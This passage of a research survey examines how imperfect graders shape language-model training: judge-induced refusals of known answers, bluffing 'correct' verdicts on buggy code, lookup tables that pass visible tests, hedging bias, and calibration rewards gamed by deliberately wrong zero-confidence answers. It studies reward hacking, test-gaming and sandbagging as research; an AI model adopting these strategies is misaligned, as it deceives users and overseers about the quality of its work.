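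Correct verdicts transferred just as poorly. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from each untrained policy and had it abstain on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, matching the trained policy's abstention rate. They scored both by the true reward, which applies the same payoffs to actual correctness and runs from 0 to 100. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline. Those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained by the judge with the reference scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred.

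Learning that "Vienna" was right for one question doesn't give the policy the answer to the next. Correctness depends on the true answer, which is different each time and isn't given to the policy with a new question. But training did teach the policy to judge in a single attempt roughly what it could previously judge only by comparing 32 samples.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category of answers

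Verdicts on kinds of question had a much larger effect. Before training, Llama answered "Rome" in all 32 samples when asked for the capital of the Roman Empire. After training with the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know". It did the same for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states that it had previously named correctly, none of which appeared in training, but it still named the capitals of present-day states.

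The training set contained 17 questions about the capitals of former states. Llama had answered 12 of them correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a 96% probability of being correct, but its threshold was about 98%. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy could still give the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about.

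An experiment showed that the twelve verdicts were responsible. Its grader copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the more lenient threshold, where the judge accepted as many answers as the key did, and only the verdicts on those twelve answers were changed. Of the unseen capitals of former states that Llama knew, it refused 5% when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. A second grader copied the rejections of another judge, Mistral-Nemo, at the strictest threshold. The table gives the share of known capitals that each policy refused.

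| Correct training answers rejected | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

The policies often distinguished between groups of questions more sharply than their judges did. The OLMo-2 judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The policy trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states. The reward for abstaining may explain this. Suppose the policy can recognize a former state but can't tell which answers about former states the judge will accept. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of them, answering receives an average reward of $a$ and abstaining receives 0.5, so the policy does best to refuse every question about former states when $a < 0.5$ and to answer them all otherwise.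 This is only a rough account, since a rule based on expected reward failed to explain the differences between judges.

The usual measures do not reveal the loss. At the strictest threshold, policies trained by judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions. Policies trained on the answer key with random rejections withheld 26.6, and abstained equally often overall. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but not how many. A sensible developer might choose the lenient threshold, because it cut Llama's wrong answers to about a third with little loss of reward. Even at that threshold, Llama lost 38% of the former capitals with one of the four judges tested and 42% with another.

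The effect extended beyond questions about capitals. On 2,569 fresh questions such as "In what country is X?", Llama policies trained by strict judges declined to give 83% of the answers they had been sure of, compared with 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. Both kinds of question come from the same dataset, PopQA, and Yue and Vance did not test whether the same happens with long answers.

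An answer key that rejects correct answers can do similar harm. On NQ-open, the key matched answers against short reference strings and rejected 37% to 39% of the correct ones. These rejections affected all kinds of questions, so the policies learned to abstain in general. Four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

### Why more judges do not help

Yue and Vance found that judges from different companies mostly rejected the same answers, which limits the benefit of combining them. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer at the strictest threshold, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers about former capitals, and policies trained on that vote refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the unseen former-capital questions.

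*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds a similar overlap in a different task, grading answers against written criteria. It examines 92 errors that another automated grader made on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Three language models repeated 55.8% of these wrong verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

Judges that make the same errors don't necessarily lack the same knowledge. On TriviaQA, when the Qwen judge rejected a correct answer at the strictest threshold, it could answer the question itself 67% to 81% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges struggle with questions they can't answer therefore explains only part of the pattern. Judges may also rate the same unusual but correct answers slightly lower, and a high threshold turns that small difference into a rejection.

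### Why rewarded form transfers

Changes in the form of answers also carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted correct answers and also most wrong answers of at least five words. In all eight runs, the policy trained with this grader gave longer answers to new questions too. To compare this error with others, they divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means that none of the effect transferred, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it did.

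| What the grader's error depended on | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|
| An arbitrary selection of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| One judge's selection of wrong answers | 0.09 |
| The length of wrong answers | 0.67 |
| The type of question | 0.77 to 0.87 |

A policy can learn a general rule only from features it can recognize when it answers. Length depends on the answer $y$, which the policy writes, so it can produce a long answer to any question. The type of question depends on the prompt $x$, which the policy can read. Whether an answer is correct depends on the true answer $z$, which the policy may not know. The policy can therefore exploit a grader's errors with one rule across questions if they follow surface-defined properties, but it has to memorize arbitrary errors one question at a time.

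A verifier without the relatum makes errors, but how much they damage new answers depends on whether they follow a pattern the policy can learn. Essays and arguments leave much more room for such patterns than short factual answers do, which may be why other experiments with reference-free judges found that policies became generally more persuasive.

Rewarding form is not always harmful. Training with the OLMo-2 judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences about twice as long as before. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Most of the corrections that Yue and Vance read were genuine, though a few were graded generously. But in the most extreme run, a smaller model trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model answered 590 of 718 new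 questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

### Replacing the judge with the policy's own vote

If a grader's knowledge of single answers barely transfers, a grader without that knowledge might do almost as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. They used the majority answer as the key if at least 20 answers agreed, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". The method needed neither a judge nor correct answers. They fixed the votes before training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward simply by making its later answers agree with each other.

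When policies were trained on their own votes, their true reward on new questions averaged only 0.2 points less than with the answer key, across the two policies and three datasets. They also refused only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. The vote measures how uncertain the policy is about each question, which is most of what a policy learned from any of the graders. It gives the policy no separate signal about former states, except where the policy itself is unsure. Better-informed graders kept a small advantage. Policies trained by Sonnet earned 2.0 points more than those trained on their own votes, and policies trained by the judge with the reference earned 3.1 more.

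The method failed for Qwen on TriviaQA, where it did 3.4 points worse than the answer key. The policy's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. When 20 to 25 of the 32 samples agreed, the majority answer was right only 47% of the time, so the reward favoured answering when abstaining would have been better. In two runs that required 27 matching samples instead, the policy did as well as with the key. Choosing that number requires some questions with known answers, and a hundred may be too few. Across repeated draws of 100 such questions, estimates of how many samples must agree for this policy to be right half the time mostly ranged from 15 to 31.

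## What does training teach when only one of two answers can be checked?

In Yue and Vance's experiments, "I don't know" earned a fixed half point, while an answer earned its reward only if a grader accepted it. A similar imbalance arises when a policy judges whether a program is correct. A verifier can confirm the answer "buggy" with one run if the policy names an input on which the program fails. No single run can confirm the answer "correct", because the program may still fail on some other input.

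Let $f(x)$ be the program's output on input $x$ and $g(x)$ the output it should give. The two answers amount to different kinds of claim:

$$\text{buggy: } \exists x\;\, f(x)\neq g(x) \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \forall x\;\, f(x)=g(x)$$

One example can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none. The failing input is a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an answer and that a checker can test. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1972 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception for functions with finitely many possible inputs, since someone could test every input, but most programs have far too many inputs for that.

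Correctness is a relation between a program and its intended behaviour on every input, and a test suite gives the verifier only part of that behaviour. A certificate gives the verifier an input where the program fails, so the verifier can check the answer "buggy" even when it can't check "correct".

Real test suites have large gaps. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write patches for 49 real bugs that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. In an average run, the tests for 57.8% of the bugs accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. For 21.8% of the bugs, the difference showed on an input described in the bug report. Ordinary training data contains fewer such cases. Among 873 patches that had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix, a language model reviewing the evidence judged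 6.9% to be wrong.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

If the reward pays for "correct" without proof, it also pays when the program is buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when training then teaches a policy to bluff. Their reward has two payments and depends on one skill:

- $b$ is the pay for the unchecked verdict, "correct", on any program.
- $r$ is the pay for "buggy" with a counterexample that the checker accepts. A rejected counterexample earns nothing.
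- $p$ is the share of the policy's counterexamples for buggy programs that the checker accepts, measured before reinforcement learning.

On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff and earns $b$ for certain. Answering "buggy" with a counterexample is an attempt and earns $pr$ on average. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by its standard deviation, so the expected advantages are

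$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

Whatever the mix, training favours attempts if $pr/b > 1$ and bluffs if $pr/b < 1$.

If $p = 0.7$, $r = 1$ and $b = 0.8$, the ratio is 0.875. In a group with four bluffs and four attempts, the expected mean reward is 0.75, so the average advantage is 0.05 for a bluff and −0.05 for an attempt. A successful counterexample earns more than a bluff, but three in ten attempts fail. Attempts would break even if the policy's success rate rose to 0.8 or the developer raised $r$ to about 1.14.

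Running some tests before rewarding "correct" also helps. If the tests catch half of the buggy programs and the policy can't predict which ones, a bluff gets an average reward of only 0.4, and the ratio rises to 1.75. An incomplete test suite can therefore make honesty more rewarding than bluffing, even though it can't prove a program correct.

### Results in logic, code and abstention

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in three settings. In the logic problems, the policy receives facts and if-then rules and decides whether a goal follows. A proof can certify that the goal follows, and a list of everything that does follow can certify that it doesn't. They still gave a reward of $b$ for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to imitate the situation with code while keeping an exact checker.

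The code problems were short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one small error. Hidden tests could have caught every error, but the reward did not use them, so each buggy function represented one that a real test suite would miss.

In the abstention setting, the policy solved school mathematics problems or replied "I don't know". A bluff here is a false claim not to know. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost $\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to all three rewards doesn't change the advantages, so this is the same reward scheme with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1+\lambda$. The threshold is $\lambda = p/(1-p)$, which is 2.34 for this model.

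A run collapsed if its final policy gave the honest answer on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff, and survived if it gave the honest answer on at least 60% of them. The table gives the nearest ratios $pr/b$ at which every run collapsed or survived.

| Setting | Unchecked answer | $p$ | Collapsed at | Survived at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | "derivable" | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
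| Logic, proofs three levels deep | "derivable" | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | "correct" | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | "correct" | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, including runs from two logic models given extra training. At a ratio of 0.78, the mathematics policy abstained on at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had solved eight times out of eight before training. In the logic runs that collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before training still largely separated the two kinds of problem, which is why Bottman and Oblomkov call the behaviour bluffing.

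These bluffs are verifier errors, which the hypothesis predicts when the rewarded property depends on something the verifier can't access. The evidence comes from purpose-built tasks and models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Most of the limits in the table come from one or two runs, and every code result comes from a single run.

The threshold also depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which gives extra weight to groups whose rewards are nearly equal. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this would lower the threshold for the easier logic problems to about 0.77, but they did not train a policy with this division.

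### Why correct programs push the policy towards bluffing

The simple comparison considers only buggy programs. On a correct program, "correct" is the right answer and earns $b$, while "buggy" earns nothing. Training therefore makes "correct" more likely on correct programs, which also makes it more likely on buggy ones because the policy uses the same word for both.

Let $h_i$ be the probability that the policy calls program $i$ buggy. GRPO learns from the verdict only if a group contains both verdicts, so a program's influence is proportional to $h_i(1-h_i)$, which is largest when the policy is undecided. Let $W_t$ be the sum of these weights over the buggy programs and $W_o$ the sum over the correct ones. Let $s$ measure how strongly an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. For code, the policy becomes more honest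 after a step if

$$\frac{\tilde p\, r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t},$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate averaged with the same weights. The derivation treats each step as small and replaces the influence between individual programs with averages.

For the Qwen coder, $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 and $s$ was 0.89 before training, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was somewhat below $p$, so honesty should rise from the first step only if the plain ratio $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. But the policy soon becomes nearly unanimous on correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks, and the required ratio falls back towards 1.

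Runs between these two values should get worse before they get better. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30. By step 100, when training ended, it was back up to 39%. A run that trained only on buggy programs, which makes $\kappa$ zero, reached 92% after 10 steps. But with no correct programs in its training, that policy called every program buggy by step 30.

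### How a check can rescue honesty

A policy that starts below the threshold can still recover if its certificates improve. It learns to write better certificates from each one that is accepted, which raises its success rate and therefore the ratio. But bluffs are displacing attempts at the same time, and the policy can't improve its certificates once it has stopped making attempts.

To isolate the effect of the check, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery. It gave a reward of $r$ for an honest verdict with probability $p$, whether or not the certificate was valid. Both rewards therefore had the same expected value at the start, but only the checker's rose as the policy improved.

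On the easier logic problems, with a ratio of 0.95, honesty first fell in all four runs with the checker, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate in these runs rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honesty or less. Across nine matched pairs that started below the threshold, honesty survived in five of the runs with the checker and collapsed in every lottery run.

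In the four runs at 0.95, certificates late in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from better certificates on the same problems, and about 1 came from the policy attempting easier problems.

The check helps only close to the threshold. Before running the harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, although they ended at 20% to 47% honesty while the lottery runs were near zero.

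The same reward produced a different result with a more skilled model. Extra training that rewarded only valid certificates had raised the model's success rate on the harder problems from 0.66 to 0.77. With the same reward values, its ratio was 1.07, compared with 0.92 for the original model, and its three runs ended at 78% to 82% honesty. The earlier training had also settled the model's verdicts on the derivable problems, so skill wasn't the only difference between the two models.

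Both policies faced the same kind of property and the same verifier, so how easily a reward can be gamed depends on the relative sizes of the rewards and the policy's skill, as well as on whether the relatum is accessible. A developer can estimate the risk before training by measuring how often the model's certificates pass, then set $r$ high at first and lower it once the pass rate has risen.

### The cost of overpaying for bugs

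Raising $r$ also pushes the models towards answering "buggy" on correct programs, so raising it indefinitely is not a solution. Bottman and Oblomkov used the measured strength of this effect to predict that both code models would start to reject correct programs at a ratio of about 2.2. The table gives the percentage of new programs that each policy judged correctly by the end of training.

| Ratio $pr/b$ | Qwen: buggy programs | Qwen: correct programs | Phi: buggy programs | Phi: correct programs |
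|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66 | 80 | 65 | 74 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 39 | 97 | 49 | 94 |
| 2 | 74 | 79 | 66 | 78 |
| 3 | 93 | 45 | 87 | 52 |

The reward mainly changed which kind of error the policies made. At a ratio of 3, both policies called about half of the correct programs buggy. The test set had equal numbers of correct and buggy programs, so overall accuracy is the average of the two columns. Even at a ratio of 2, training raised overall accuracy only from 73% to 76.5% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 72% for Phi.

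The two verdicts are easier to balance if the verifier has a fuller set of tests than the model being trained can see. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge programs from programming contests without showing it the official tests. At first, they based the reward only on the verdict. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn reward by rejecting most of them, and it nearly stopped running its own tests. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

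In the final version, correctly rejecting a program earned only 0.05 without evidence, and a counterexample, an input that broke the program, added 0.75. Smaller rewards for intermediate steps brought the total to 1. Accepting a program also earned 1, but only if it passed the hidden tests, so accepting a faulty program was rewarded only when those tests missed the bug. With this reward, the share of faulty programs for which the policy found a working counterexample rose from 40.6% to 62.7%. A counterexample could also earn a bonus by breaking a program that the official tests had accepted, so the verifier could use counterexamples to detect failures that its own tests had missed.

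### Passing visible tests without solving the task

Incomplete tests create the same problem when the policy writes the program itself. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing tests they could read in the prompt. The pass rate on these tests quickly approached 100%, while accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The policies increasingly returned lookup tables listing the expected output for each visible test.

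Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison suggests why. A lookup table is certain to earn the full reward, while a real repair earns the same reward only if it works. When $b = r$, the ratio of the repair's expected reward to the lookup table's is $p$, the probability that the repair works. Because $p$ can't exceed 1, making the policy more skilled can at best produce a tie.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that the gap between visible and hidden test scores does not prove gaming by itself, because an honest attempt can also pass a few tests and fail others. The lookup tables are stronger evidence. The same caution applies to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents visible tests of single features and then used hidden tests of those features in combination. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but more capable models had smaller gaps between their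 visible and hidden scores. This may be because they gamed the tests less or simply because they were better at programming.

Incomplete tests don't always make a policy worse. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred generated ones. For the main model, nearly half of the rewarded solutions that failed the larger suite were actually wrong. But after 400 steps, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than those trained on the larger suite. Wrong solutions did not become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same errors.

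The difference may arise because a lookup table works for any task with visible tests, whereas an accidental gap in one task's tests rewards a particular wrong program. That would match Yue and Vance's finding that policies apply a grader's errors to new questions only when the errors follow a pattern. Policies can still find shortcuts for single tasks. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a problem whose two examples used the inputs 3 and 7, with the answer 1 for both. The policy learned to return 1 for every number that is one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Adding tests for cases not yet covered reduced this kind of gaming from 22.3% to 2.1%.

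## Can calibration be faked, and which rewards prevent it?

A policy that either answers or says "I don't know" can express doubt only crudely. It can instead answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the policy's $N$ answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the share of correct answers with the average stated confidence, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

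$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose a policy gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers with 95% confidence, of which 75 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in the first bin and 0.20 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10.

A single wrong answer at 70% confidence doesn't show that a policy is miscalibrated, because a calibrated policy gets three in ten such answers wrong. Even over many answers, a policy that is right 60% of the time can reach a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) by stating 60% every time, which doesn't help the user tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC and the Brier score. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.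 The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 60% every time gives a Brier score of 0.24. A policy that states 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and is right at those rates, has the same accuracy but a better score of 0.15.

### Hedging words as an imitation of calibration

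People usually express doubt in words such as "probably" and "I think". Whether an answer contains these words is a surface-defined property, and a policy can add them to any answer, right or wrong. According to *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the hedges language models use often do not reflect the models' internal confidence.

A grader that doesn't know the truth can judge only how an answer is worded. In experiments, graders mostly penalized hedging, though in principle they could reward it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored statements with different wording. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. The people whose choices train such models showed a similar bias against doubt but no preference for expressions of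 certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected. Models trained on human feedback used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while the versions without that training used more expressions of doubt.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on copies of the same answer that differed only in the numerical confidence score at the end. The models consistently gave higher rewards to copies with higher confidence scores, whether the original dataset marked the answer as good or bad.

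A judge's penalty for expressed uncertainty can outweigh real differences in quality. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding expressions of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers, without changing their content, reduced that share to 22.8%. The bias persists in newer models. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three language models reviewed research papers, and adding hedges to confidently worded versions lowered the scores all three gave.

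Such graders reward a policy for sounding sure whether or not it is right. Reversing the preference wouldn't help, because a policy rewarded for hedging could hedge everywhere. To reward calibration, the grader has to know which answers are right. The hypothesis predicts this verifier error when the grader can't access the relatum.

### Why scoring accuracy alone rewards guessing

A reward that depends only on correctness doesn't train a policy to state its confidence accurately, even if the grader has an answer key, because the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Such a reward also favors guessing over admitting ignorance, as in Shi and colleagues' training on solvable problems.

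In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this incentive to explain why models keep inventing facts. They asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different wrong expansion, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and none answered that it didn't know. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

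"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that a pretrained model's rate of invented facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

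Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases, but developers choose models and methods largely by accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Better models won't remove the conflict completely, since some questions have no available answer, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model can always abstain.

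The classic remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer, as Bottman and Oblomkov did in their abstention runs. Answering then beats abstaining, which earns nothing, only if the chance $p$ of being right exceeds a threshold $t$:

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, for example, makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess when errors aren't penalized and abstain when the penalty is high.

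They tested the effect on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under open rubrics, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

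These results concern testing, and a penalty that makes sense in a test may be hard to train on. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that the threshold describes an ideal policy, but a real policy may misjudge its chances or fail to learn the rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a different threshold $t$ stated in each prompt. The threshold hardly affected how often the model refused, and it refused too often even when there was no penalty for errors. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) shows in theory how such training can collapse. Once the policy abstains in every response of a GRPO group, the reward provides no gradient toward answering again.

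### A reward for correctness and honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the policy state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - (1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

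If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The policy therefore earns the most by stating $q = p$, which yields $p^2$. At $p = 0.7$, stating $q = 0.7$ earns 0.49, while claiming certainty earns 0.40. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0, so an honest attempt with any chance of success is better. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

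This reward also gives a policy less for always stating its average accuracy than for separating its stronger answers from its weaker ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% earns 0.36. If it instead states 90% on the half of its answers that are right 90% of the time, and 30% on the half that are right 30% of the time, it earns the average of 0.81 and 0.09, which is 0.45.

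A score is called a proper scoring rule if its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Squared error meets this condition, but absolute error does not. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, which would encourage the overconfidence it was meant to prevent. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, this penalty averages 0.42 if the model gives its confidence as 70%, but only 0.30 if it claims certainty.

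Wu and colleagues reached the same reward as Damani and colleagues by starting from Kalai's penalties. They no longer told the policy a threshold. Instead, the policy stated a confidence $q$, and a rule treated the answer as an abstention whenever $q$ was below $t$. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for abstaining, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a right answer, this gives

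$$\int_0^q 1\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2q - q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2,$$

and the same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-q^2$. The squared-error reward thus prepares a policy for every possible cost of error at once. In their experiments, the small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was comparable to that of Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

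Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could only guess at many of the answers.

On ordinary HotpotQA questions, training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and an ECE of 0.37. Adding the confidence term to the reward gave an accuracy of 62.1% and an ECE of 0.03. The correctness-only model's lack of practice at stating a confidence doesn't explain the gap, since telling it to analyse its uncertainty first lowered its ECE only to 0.34. The confidence term also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model wasn't just stating the same well-chosen confidence for every question.

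The same two policies did less well on other kinds of questions.

| Test set | Accuracy with confidence reward | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GPQA | 42% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.88 | 0.34 |

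Across the six unfamiliar sets, the average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the policy trained on correctness alone appears much better calibrated. Damani and colleagues explain that it stated 85% to 100% confidence on all questions in every dataset, which happened to match its accuracy of about 90% on this test. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the other policy.

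The policy must be mostly underconfident where its ECE is 0.30 at 91% accuracy, and mostly overconfident where its ECE is 0.34 at 12% accuracy. So it seems to have carried over a level of confidence that suited its training questions, along with some ability to tell good answers from bad ones.

The calibrated policy still invented answers. When asked a SimpleQA question about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, both the policy trained on correctness alone and the one trained with the confidence term gave a wrong name. The first gave its answer 100% confidence, while the second gave 25%.

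Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026) tried the same reward in their own training runs on mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced ECE from 0.40 to 0.22 on mathematics tests and from 0.50 to 0.20 on other subjects, but accuracy fell by about two points on both. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy in mathematics fell from 59.5% to 52.1%. The reward is highest for an honest policy that answers as well as it can, but training doesn't necessarily find that policy.

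### Spoiling the answer to match the confidence

The correctness term is needed even though the squared error alone is already a proper scoring rule. Without it, a policy that tries to answer correctly, succeeds with probability $p$, and reports $p$ as its confidence gets an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is negative unless success or failure is certain. Certain failure is easier to arrange than certain success, so the policy can get the maximum reward of zero by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

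Damani and colleagues took a policy already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the squared error alone. The policy soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.00.

The grader had the truth and graded correctly, since the answers were wrong and the policy had stated a 0% chance that they were right. Calibration is a relation between stated confidence and the correctness of an answer, and the policy writes both the confidence and the answer. It can match the two by changing either its confidence or its chance of being right. A weather forecaster who announces a 0% chance of rain can't prevent rain, but a policy can easily make its own answer wrong. The hypothesis predicts this kind of trivial satisfaction when the relatum is accessible, and it resembles copying a source to produce a faithful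 summary.

One solution is to stop the reward from acting on the answer. When Damani and colleagues applied the squared-error reward only to the text about confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach without reinforcement learning. After the model writes an answer, the method weights the squared error of each confidence from 0 to 100% by the probability that the model would state it, and training reduces the sum. On HotpotQA, this lowered the ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model.

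### How a doubled penalty makes wrong answers pay

The alternative is to reward correctness enough that spoiling an answer never pays. The balance between the two terms is delicate. If the developer doubles the squared-error penalty to encourage better calibration, honesty about confidence is still best for any given answer, but an honest attempt now earns

$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p-1).$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.25$, an honest attempt earns −0.125, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. The policy therefore maximizes its reward by trying the questions it will probably get right and deliberately failing the others.

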